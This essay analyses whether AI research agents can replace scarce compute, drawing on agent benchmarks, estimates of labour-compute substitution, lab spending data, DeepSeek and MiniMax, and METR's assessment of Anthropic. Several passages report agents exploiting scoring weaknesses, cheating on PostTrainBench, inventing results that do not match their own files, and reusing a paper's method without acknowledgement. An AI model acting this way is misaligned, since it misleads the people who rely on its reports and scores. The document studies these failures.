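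The agents lacked both new ideas and the skill to carry out a known one. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any agent by partly rebuilding SDPO, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO but gave up after several poor results. Fable 5 could not match the published score even when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text.

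The comparison is hard on the agents, though, because SDPO is one success from a field in which many teams try many things. A typical human team with 3,000 chip-hours might also fail to match it. The budget is also small for this kind of work, since a single early test in the reinforcement learning study by Khatri and colleagues used more. InnovationEval is therefore good evidence that agents can't yet reliably produce post-training advances on a small budget, but it covers only one target and doesn't show how people would have done.

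Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed one agent for about ten weeks. The agent submitted around 150 jobs and used about 2,400 chip-hours. It was trying to improve an unusual image-recognition network in which attention compares channels (the different features the network computes) instead of positions in the image. It tested about a hundred changes, one at a time. One early change produced roughly 80% of the total gain on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Dozens of later changes achieved very little until the researchers gave the agent access to published papers and let it edit more of the code. The final design was usable on the much larger ImageNet dataset but performed worse than the best existing designs.

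The agent mostly proposed small, safe changes, which Safdar and Saadeldin attribute more to the experiment's rules than to the model. The agent kept only changes that improved the score. Suppose one change lowers accuracy by a point on its own but raises it by three points when combined with a second change. The agent would discard the first change after testing it and never find the pair. A laboratory could let agents pursue several versions at once, but each version would need its own experiments. The researchers also supplied some of the ideas. They asked for bolder ones and listed five possible directions, and the agent adapted all five. This was a single run with no human team for comparison, so it shows how progress can stall but not how often this happens.

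### Research without a ready-made score

Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much agents depend on a clear score. On four of their tasks, they hid the scoring method and removed the data agents used to check their progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts had been able to see the score. Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden one. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, but results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

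Peter Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions that came with no score. In their "shadow evaluations", agents worked on the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, and the papers' authors reviewed the results. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with an additional run on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, they had six days, chips to run experiments on and $3,000 for model use. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had spent only $1,130 and $1,235, so they did not fail for lack of money to spend on further thinking.

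*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers' own account in AI as Normal Technology, reports that the agents proposed directions the reviewers found impressive, but abandoned the most ambitious ones within a day based on tests with poor or synthetic data. Their review tools flagged many of the faults the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A laboratory that told its agents to save compute could easily get more of this behaviour, since a small test saves compute only if it can detect a good idea. However, there were only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

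Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, had three agents write 117 papers on 13 computer science topics. None reached the standard of a top conference. When the agents repeated the topics that needed AI chips, using an H100 instead of an older A6000, review scores fell from 4.51 to 4.26 on a ten-point scale. Zhang and colleagues concluded that compute was not the bottleneck, though the fall is too small to suggest that better chips do harm. The papers suffered from experiments that were too small, plans that the agents only partly carried out, and invented results. In 77% of the papers by one agent, Kimi Code, the reported numbers did not match the agent's own files.

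Judging such work also takes effort. An automated reviewer that saw only the finished papers gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45, slightly above its average for human submissions to a leading conference. When reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, the average for Claude Code's papers fell by 0.85. A laboratory that rewarded agents for papers that read well would have rewarded some of the invented results.

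Five models again fell short in a later test, which Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reported in November. The test has 25 machine-learning research challenges. The agents had 12 hours on H100 chips and had to design their own measures of success.

### Easy to score is not the same as light on compute

A laboratory will probably give its agents more of the work they do well, which for now means work whose results can be scored quickly. Such results can still take a lot of compute to produce, so this change would not necessarily be a shift toward compute-light research, though it could look like one from outside.

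| | Little compute per test | A lot of compute per test |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, automatic score | Choosing the mix of training data with tiny models | Reinforcement learning on checkable maths problems |
| No clear score | Deciding which interpretability finding to follow up | Finding out whether a new network design has weaknesses that appear only at scale |

Agents that chose only research with clear scores would work on data mixtures, which would suit a laboratory short of chips. But they would also queue many variations on reinforcement learning, each needing thousands of chip-hours. They would neglect questions where extra thinking might save the most compute, such as which interpretability finding to pursue.

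Agents also tend to take shortcuts when the scoring is clear. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examines 252 solutions to AI research tasks, each the best of three attempts. Only three contained a new approach, while 16 exploited a weakness in the scoring. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, in which an agent repeatedly edits a small training program and keeps the edits that help, produced modest gains. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the successful changes included adjustments to an optimizer's constants and even a change of random seed. Karpathy considered the adjustments real but not groundbreaking, and found the agents "cagey" on open-ended ideas.

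*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours on one H100 to turn a base model into a useful assistant, using data and methods they chose themselves. The score is an average across four small base models and seven benchmarks (Epoch AI, *PostTrainBench*). In results from early 2026, the leading agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and scored 23.2%. That is about five points higher than the 18.1% achieved by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, with no training, according to Thinking Aides' *To Train or To Game*. The blog also warns that cheating was often the easiest way for an agent to raise its score.

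*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports that Anthropic's automated alignment researchers mitigated ten known kinds of failure in which a model behaves differently from how its developers intend. This research is useful, and more agents could presumably do more of it, but the agents had the advantage of working on well-defined problems and did not have to discover what was wrong.

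Anthropic also compared the novelty of the agents' ideas with that of 30 human ideas. Three Claude models judged each idea twice, scoring how much it differed from earlier work and, separately, how surprising it was. Separate scores make sense because an obvious method may never have been published. But neither score measures whether the method works, and the judges may share blind spots with agents from the same company.

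Agents can take on more research if people turn open questions into scored tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each of their tasks took about 30 hours of work to design and build. This work is labour-intensive but probably needs little compute, so it suits a laboratory with many researchers and few chips. People may have to do much of it, because an agent that sets its own test can make the test too easy or measure the wrong thing.

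### Small budgets and fast-changing models

Most of these experiments used small models and at most a few chips, so they provide little evidence about how agents would manage the large runs that compute-heavy research needs. An agent can get a full score for an improvement that would disappear at scale. OpenRSI, a group building a larger benchmark, has announced sample tasks that would take between 5,815 and 20,864 H100-hours per run. The largest would use about 500 times the compute of a TasteVal run, and few outside groups could afford to repeat it often enough to tell whether a result came from skill or luck.

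Researchers also struggle to compare newer models with older ones on the same problem. Astra's better score on InnovationEval probably reflects knowledge of the SDPO paper more than a better ability to do research. Jaffe and Sherburn keep their tasks secret for this reason, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the tasks resemble real research at a laboratory.

Poor results from older models go out of date quickly. With the compute multiplier doubling every three months, a model released six months after another would need a quarter of the compute to reach the same score on TasteVal. Zhang and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which are already several versions old. Models might overcome their weakness on unscored work nearly as fast. Hiding the score roughly halved the multiplier for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0, equivalent to losing about three months of progress on the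 current trend. But even with the score hidden, those four tasks had a fixed goal, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide what a good answer would look like.

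## Company records: how far labour has replaced compute

Tests of research agents last hours or days and use few chips, while AI companies have spent a decade deciding how many people to hire and how much compute to buy. Whitfill and Wu used those decisions to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and research compute. The estimate depends on what counts as compute, and one of their two main estimates is above 1 while the other is below 1.

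### What wages and chip prices reveal

Whitfill and Wu assume that a laboratory buys whichever mix of staff and compute gets a given amount of research done most cheaply. Let H be staff, K research compute, w the wage and r the price of compute. The cheapest mix then satisfies

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

where σ (sigma) is the elasticity. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. If σ is 0.5, the laboratory raises compute per employee 1.4-fold, and its compute bill shrinks relative to its wage bill. If σ is 2, it raises compute per employee fourfold, and its compute bill doubles relative to its wage bill. The size of the response therefore gives the elasticity.

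The data consist of 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts come from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other staff. Wages come from company accounts where these exist, and otherwise mostly from job postings, salary websites and news reports. Compute prices are the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024.

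The first version of the estimate gives an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 once Whitfill and Wu allow for doubts about the data.

The second version counts experiments close in size to the largest training runs. If T is training compute, a laboratory can run

E = x × K/T

such experiments, where x measures how well smaller runs stand in for large ones. If researchers can extrapolate from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. The estimated elasticity between these experiments and labour is −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 with the same allowance. An elasticity can't be negative, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the number of experiments rose too.

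The reversal comes from how the price of compute is measured. If compute gets 30% cheaper each year while the largest runs grow fourfold, an experiment of fixed size gets cheaper, but one of frontier size costs 2.8 times as much as it did the year before. Companies were spending a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they were using it to replace labour if its price was falling, but that they couldn't do without the experiments that matter if those were getting more expensive.

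Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data. In the table, the wider standard errors are in brackets. The last column applies the first version's elasticity to a laboratory with 100 times the labour, fixed compute and equal weights.

| Data | First version (compute) | Second version (frontier experiments) | Pace of research under the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) | 35× |
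| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) | 22× |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) | 36× |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) | 33× |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) | 7× |

The last row differs more than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they call the results qualitatively similar throughout. Its elasticity of 0.89 makes labour and compute complements, although the error range includes 1. The ceiling at that elasticity is about 325 times today's pace, so no laboratory would reach it soon. The bigger worry is that recalculating a single price moved the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89.

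### Problems with the estimates

The most troublesome assumption is that research compute is always a third of training compute. This means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, so all the variation in experiments per employee comes from headcount. The second estimate therefore shows only that, at a given level of training compute, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with about 1% more staff. That is weak evidence of how well people can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio of research to training compute has changed a lot over time.

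They also argue that if the first version were correct, allowing for training compute should not change the answer, but it does. However, they calculated research compute from training compute, so training compute appears on both sides of the equation, and adding it could easily change the answer even if the first version were right.

Readers who discussed the paper online raised other objections, including that the method puts OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 at about $30 million, when the company reportedly spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. An error of constant size would change only the constant in the equation, but an error that grew over time would distort the estimate. If wages rose 40% a year relative to the price of compute, and true research compute grew 20% a year faster than the assumed figure, the first estimate would be too low by about 0.5.

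Another objection was that better software lets each chip do more research, so the effective price of compute fell faster than the rental price. If software doubles what a chip can do every eight months and relative prices again change by 40% a year, the first estimate falls from 2.58 to about 1.4. Labour and compute would still be substitutes, but much weaker ones. The second estimate would not change, because better software improves the efficiency of the largest runs and the experiments equally.

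The formula also treats all researchers as equally able and equally fast. A company could hire more people during those years, but none who thought 30 times as fast, so the record contains no evidence about the effect of such speed.

Even perfect data would come from companies adapting to compute that was getting cheaper relative to people, whereas in a laboratory full of agents, compute would be getting more expensive relative to labour. The formula assumes that the elasticity is the same at every ratio of labour to compute, and nobody has tested that for AI research.

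If the second version is closer to the truth, a laboratory short of chips can still try to raise x, which measures how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Whitfill and Wu point out that x doesn't affect their estimate as long as it stays constant, but automated researchers might devote much of their labour to raising it. So far, small experiments have been much better predictors in data curation than in reinforcement learning.

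### Spending on people, experiments and final runs

Company accounts now provide better data on these budgets than Whitfill and Wu had. Epoch AI compiled the costs of Anthropic and two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which both published detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
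| Compute for research and training | $4.1 billion (42%) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Compute for serving customers | $2.7 billion (28%) | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | included above | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |

The Anthropic column relies on press reports of projections, and the company's filing has since given higher figures. The filing recorded $7.3 billion of compute and infrastructure costs for 2025, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion, which implies operating costs of about $12.65 billion. Compute was therefore about 58% of costs in 2025, compared with 70% in Epoch AI's table. In the first half of 2026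 it was about 53%.

That fall isn't evidence that labour is replacing compute. Of the roughly $8 billion that Anthropic spent on things other than compute in that half-year, about $3 billion went on partner fees and marketing, based on the margins Tom's Hardware reports. Compute spending was also still rising steeply. You's estimate for the third quarter of 2026 is nearly $10 billion, more than in the entire first half and up from $433 million in all of 2023.

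Companies use most of their research and training compute for work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of final runs with total spending on research and training compute. For the two Chinese companies in the comparison, they estimated each run's cost from its number of operations, the chips' speed and rental price, and how fully the company used the chips.

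| Company | Research and training compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. These are shares of spending, and the shares of computation could differ because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run. MiniMax's figure is also uncertain because a single video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40% of the company's final-run compute. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers the figure to 12.2%.

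These figures conflict with the assumption that research compute is a third of training compute. OpenAI spent about nine times as much outside the final runs as it did on them. "Training" in the earlier press report presumably included a good deal of experimentation.

A laboratory could gain a lot by wasting less of the compute it uses outside final runs. With OpenAI's proportions, saving a tenth of that compute would allow final runs almost twice as large. Cancelling every final run, by contrast, would add only about 11% to the compute available for other work.

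Leaving out final runs, MiniMax and Z.ai spent about 70% of their combined staff and research compute budgets on compute. Using shares of spending as the weights on labour and compute gives compute a weight of 0.7. At an elasticity of 1, 100 times the labour would then make research about four times as fast. However, the staff costs include people who do no research, so this weight on compute is too low, and the elasticity can't be estimated from a single year's budget.

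Companies may also be far from the best split of spending between researchers and compute. One reader of Whitfill and Wu's work guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its research output 1.5-fold, while doubling its chips would raise it only 1.18-fold. On those guesses, Anthropic should spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The reader thought the actual ratio was only about 0.28, which is too low by a factor of nine. OpenAI's reported 2024 spending, $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, gives a ratio of 0.7, which on the same guesses is too low by a factor of about 3.5. Perhaps good researchers are scarce, or a company can't absorb new people quickly. In either case, budgets wouldn't correctly measure what another researcher adds, and neither would a regression that assumes companies minimise costs.

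### DeepSeek and MiniMax

Some laboratories have already had to work with too few chips, which makes them a rough natural experiment. The best known is DeepSeek, a Chinese company. American export controls kept it from buying the most advanced chips, and it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips.

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek also compressed the memory that attention needs, did much of the arithmetic at low precision, and arranged the work so that chips could calculate while data moved between them. According to its technical report, training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which V3 matched or beat on many tests, took about 11 times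 as many chip-hours.

DeepSeek said that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and experiments. If final runs made up the same share of spending at DeepSeek as at the three companies in the table, DeepSeek spent between $25 million and $58 million in total on research and training compute.

V3's design saves compute when DeepSeek trains and runs the model, but finding such a design can still take a lot of compute. One of the design's changes was to train the model to predict more than one token ahead. Before adopting it, DeepSeek tested it on a model with about 229 billion parameters, trained on 540 billion tokens of text. Fifty to a hundred runs of that size would use as much compute as training V3. Work on the low-precision arithmetic and the scheduling of work across chips was probably closer to research that needs little compute, since engineers can check much of that code in short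 runs.

DeepSeek then used V3 as the base for its reasoning model, R1. It later disclosed that training R1 took about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, on top of the cost of V3. DeepSeek also tried two ways of teaching a smaller open model, with 32 billion parameters, to reason. The small model scored 47% on AIME 2024 after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 73% after distillation, which meant fine-tuning it on examples written by R1. Distillation also took far less compute, but it was possible only because R1 already existed. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the current limits might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

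DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering for R1 because evaluating each attempt took too long. Extra labour might have helped, because more agents could build faster checks.

In V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek changed attention so that each token uses only some of the earlier ones, which reduces the compute needed for long documents. It did this by training an existing model on about 944 billion more tokens, roughly 6% as many as V3's pre-training used. Adapting a finished model is a good way to try a new design with limited chips, but it doesn't work for designs too different from the old one. DeepSeek also raised its post-training compute to more than 10% of pre-training compute, compared with 3.75% for the reinforcement learning of R1-Zero.

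DeepSeek said that V3.2 knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute, and that it planned to fix this by scaling up pre-training. It also said that V3.2 often needed more tokens than Google's Gemini 3 Pro to reach the same quality. DeepSeek had strong reasons to avoid compute-heavy work, yet it had moved further into reinforcement learning and also wanted larger pre-training runs.

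MiniMax spent only about a thirty-fifth as much as OpenAI on research and training compute. It also tried to save compute through its attention design, but returned to full attention after weaknesses appeared at larger scale. It still ran expensive experiments, and more than three-quarters of its research and training compute budget went to work other than final runs.

Neither record rules out a large shift towards data curation. Companies publish much less about their data than about their network designs, so their papers probably understate that work. Neither company had anything like 100 times the labour of its rivals, so the records are better evidence of how an ordinary number of researchers adapts to scarce chips than of how a vast research staff would.

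### How much the followers borrowed

Barnett's catalogue of 36 innovations gives some reason to think that scarce compute need not stop researchers from discovering better methods. About half of the innovations would have been possible even with compute capped at the amount used to train GPT-2. But this figure counts each innovation equally, regardless of how much it improved the final model, and many of the innovations in V3 came from other laboratories.

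A company that trails the leaders can avoid a lot of research by learning which ideas worked elsewhere. It can read papers, study a rival's model or train on that model's output. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, more than either DeepSeek or Moonshot, two other Chinese companies, had collected. When such a company seems to have replaced compute with labour, it may have relied partly on compute that its rivals used.

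If copying saved followers most of the cost of experiments, they should spend a larger share on final runs than leaders do. The central estimate for MiniMax fits this, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and data from three companies with wide error ranges isn't enough to tell whether copying has this effect. Epoch AI argues that copying has not removed the need for experiments, since both Chinese companies still spend much more on them than on final runs. It adds that leaders can copy too, especially when a follower publishes its model, and that researchers move in both directions.

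Followers such as DeepSeek had an advantage that a frontier laboratory with fixed compute would lack. By the time DeepSeek trained R1, OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked. A laboratory at the frontier has to find out for itself which directions are worth pursuing, and its failed experiments use up its own compute.

### What researchers expect from more or better staff

Forethought also asked researchers how fast overall progress would be with the same compute but 900 times as much labour, the increase that Davidson and Houlden modelled. The researchers thought it might be between 2 and 20 times as fast. With equal weights on labour and compute, this corresponds to an elasticity between about 0.5 and 0.93. But an elasticity of 1 with a weight of 0.7 on compute would make progress about 8 times as fast, which is also within the range. The interviews therefore don't show whether fixed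 compute sets a hard limit on progress or labour just has a low weight, and there were only five.

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo surveyed eight researchers about how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the company's best. The median answer was six times as fast. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a better researcher is simply worth several ordinary ones. On that view, with a ρ of −0.4 and equal weights, even unlimited labour would make research only 5.7 times as fast. A sixfold speed-up would take 100 times the labour at a ρ of −0.2, and 36 times at a ρ of 0 (an elasticity of 1).

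The guess makes more sense if the best researchers get more out of each chip-hour by choosing better experiments and abandoning bad ones early. If they made every unit of labour and compute six times as productive, progress would be six times as fast whatever the elasticity. Eight guesses aren't enough to show that such researchers are as numerous or as productive as the respondents assumed. If the guesses are roughly right, though, a laboratory short of chips would gain more from improving its agents' research judgment, which has been their weakest skill, than from running more agents.

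## What happened at Anthropic as its researchers became more productive

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled what each researcher got done, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. METR heard that the agents mostly assisted people and contributed little on their own, so Anthropic was still far from a laboratory full of automated researchers. It is the closest case so far, though, and METR studied it from the inside, so researchers' guesses about abundant labour can be compared with what happened there.

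### METR's assessment

The fullest account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. The team took no payment, although Anthropic gave them free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). According to METR's list of the team's access, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi, the team held about fifteen interviews and saw test scores for unreleased models, headcounts, training compute in many areas, and records of how efficient pre-training and reinforcement learning had become. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

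Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

The estimate depends a lot on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress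 from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a normal pace look fast. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, but it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Some acceleration seems likely, but a doubling is much less certain.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it now, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the project, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

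METR also saw no sign of a major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, whether in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. It says it lacks confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding is therefore weak evidence against the compute-bottleneck objection.

### How much more productive the researchers became

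In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express, that is double what they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's gain doesn't carry over to the whole company. In METR's May survey on AI use (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

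Another approach is to ask how productive researchers would have to be to explain a doubling of progress. Ryan Greenblatt gives a formula for this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. With L as research labour and K as research compute, he takes software progress to be proportional to

L^0.55 × K^0.45

He also guesses that software accounts for two-thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for one-third. If overall progress doubled while training compute kept growing at its old rate, software progress must have become 2.5 times as fast, because 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. If research compute also kept to its old trend, researchers would have to be 5.3 times as productive (2.5^(1/0.55)).

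By the same formula, a twelvefold gain in productivity would make overall progress almost three times as fast, so the staff polls look too high. But Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and also finds 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute plausible. With those exponents, twelve times the labour would make overall progress only 1.7 times as fast. Cotra gives labour and compute roughly equal weight and estimates an uplift of about 10. Her figure is higher than Greenblatt's formula implies partly because she allows for ideas becoming harder to find.

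All these calculations assume that research compute did not speed up along with labour.

### Research compute as a second cause

Denain and Wu found that final training runs use only a small part of a laboratory's research and training compute, so ruling out training compute does not rule out research compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argued on 28 November that Anthropic had a strong reason to increase its research compute as its researchers became more productive.

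He uses Greenblatt's formula. Suppose AI makes researchers u times as productive. If research compute doesn't change, software progress becomes u^0.55 times as fast. However, each chip-hour is now worth more, because researchers have more ideas ready to test on it. The gain from one more unit of compute is proportional to (L/K)^0.55. If compute costs the same as before, and faster progress is worth as much as before, the laboratory should add research compute until L/K returns to its old value. That means multiplying research compute by u as well. Software progress is then

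u^0.55 × u^0.45 = u

times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of the combined gain comes from AI's effect on labour and 45% from the extra compute.

Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model, he attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to research compute, and leaves 20% unexplained. If software progress became 2.5 times as fast, the same shares give these factors:

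| Source | Share of the acceleration | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on labour | 44% | 1.50 |
| Extra research compute | 36% | 1.39 |
| Unexplained | 20% | 1.20 |
| Total | 100% | 2.50 |

In this account, researchers need to be only 2.1 times as productive. If research compute had stayed on its old trend, they would need to be 3.8 times as productive to produce the same 80%.

METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% could both be right. If Anthropic added research compute because AI had made that compute more valuable, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute, so it's reasonable to credit AI with both. But Tadepalli's split is more useful for a laboratory that can't get more chips. If its researchers became 2.1 times as productive with no extra compute, its software progress would be only 1.5 times as fast.

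If he is right, Anthropic is also a poor test of whether scarce compute pushes research towards work that needs less of it, because its research compute has kept up with its labour and so has not become scarcer.

### If extra compute is expensive or slow to arrive

Tadepalli's result depends on the assumption that each extra unit of compute costs the same however much the laboratory uses, which he acknowledges is probably false. Anthropic would have to buy more chips or take them from training and customers, and it would presumably take them first from the uses it could most easily spare.

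Suppose the price of one more unit is multiplied by 2^ε (epsilon) each time research compute doubles. Under Greenblatt's formula, AI's share of the gain from labour and compute together is

(0.55 + ε)/(1 + ε)

The table shows the effect of different prices. The last column multiplies this share by 80%, as in Tadepalli's main calculation.

| Price multiplier for each doubling of research compute | Best increase in research compute when labour doubles | AI's share of the gain from labour and compute | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
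|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant price) | 2.00× | 55% | 44% |
| 1.15 | 1.66× | 63% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 1.40× | 72% | 57% |
| 2 | 1.28× | 78% | 62% |
| 2.4 | 1.24× | 80% | 64% |

AI's share is below half only if the price rises by less than about 15% with each doubling. That seems unlikely for a company that orders capacity more than a year ahead and whose customers already want more compute than it can supply. Barlark reports that, by Tadepalli's figures, the price would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling for AI's share to reach 80%. The formula gives about 2.4-fold, but this 80% is AI's share of what labour and compute contributed together. If a fifth of the acceleration still has other causes, AI's share of the whole is 64%. AI's effect on labour could account for all of METR's 80% only if research compute had stayed on its old trend.

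The choice of exponents matters just as much. At a constant price, AI's share of the whole acceleration is 56% if the exponent on labour is 0.7 and 24% if it is 0.3. If the price doubles with each doubling of compute, those shares become 68% and 52%. Tadepalli supports a low exponent on labour by citing Epoch AI's estimates that companies spend less on staff than on research compute. Like earlier inferences from budgets, this one holds only if companies divide their spending between the two in a nearly optimal way. His claim that research compute explains part of the acceleration is fairly robust, but his claim that AI explains less than half is not, because it holds in only one of these four cases.

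The formula also fixes the elasticity of substitution at 1, which is between Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates. If labour and compute are complements, researchers need compute even more as they become more productive, and a laboratory will pay more for it. Barlark says that in that case AI's share stays below 75% even if the price quadruples with each doubling.

Anthropic may also have been slow to reallocate its compute. AI's share of the combined gain would reach 80% only if, after a full year, Anthropic had moved less than a third of the way to the best division of compute. Tadepalli finds this implausible because he would be "shocked" if frontier laboratories did not obsess every month over how they divide their compute.

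He is probably right about chips that Anthropic already has, but new ones take longer to arrive, and researchers' productivity kept rising in the meantime. Suppose that productivity doubled every six months for a year and that research compute lagged six months behind. After the year, researchers would be four times as productive but have only twice the compute. On a logarithmic scale, Anthropic would have made half the best adjustment, and AI's share of the whole acceleration would be 57%. The lag would be shorter if Anthropic had foreseen the gains when it ordered its chips.

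Anthropic's accounts don't show whether the compute it used for experiments grew faster than before. A few published figures would settle much of this question.

### More experiments, but of unknown size and kind

The interviews suggest that staff ran more experiments. One researcher said people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see which work, and another said "claudification" let them try many more experiments at once. A third said they were "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Barlark takes these quotations from a post by Tadepalli, who uses them as evidence that extra labour increased the demand for compute.

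The third remark is consistent with METR's finding of no major bottleneck, because researchers can wait for chips every day at a company that is still accelerating. Tadepalli attributes this to Anthropic's ability to keep adding research compute. If so, METR's finding would not apply to a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips.

None of these remarks shows whether the experiments became larger or smaller. If a team runs ten times as many experiments with three times the compute, the average experiment uses 30% as much compute as before. If the largest training run also grew fourfold, the ratio of the average experiment's compute to that run's fell to 7.5% of its earlier value. The team might be running smaller tests of the same pre-training designs, or it might have moved to data curation.

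Staff could also have used some of their extra time to make experiments more informative. The leader of Anthropic's Science of Scaling team describes its job as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models". Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* presents part of the work as reducing uncertainty before the company uses the compute. That sounds like a way to do compute-heavy research with less compute, although the team's existence doesn't show that Anthropic changed its priorities.

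According to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the share of work that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The index runs from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (no human involvement), and "leads" corresponds to AL4. By August, more than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

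A change in the kind of research could raise the index even if Claude got no better. Suppose Claude leads 40% of data work and 10% of pre-training work. If the lab moves from an equal mix of the two to 80% data work, the index rises from 25% to 34%. We can't separate this effect from improvements in the agents using only the published total, though a change in the mix is unlikely to explain most of the rise from under 1%.

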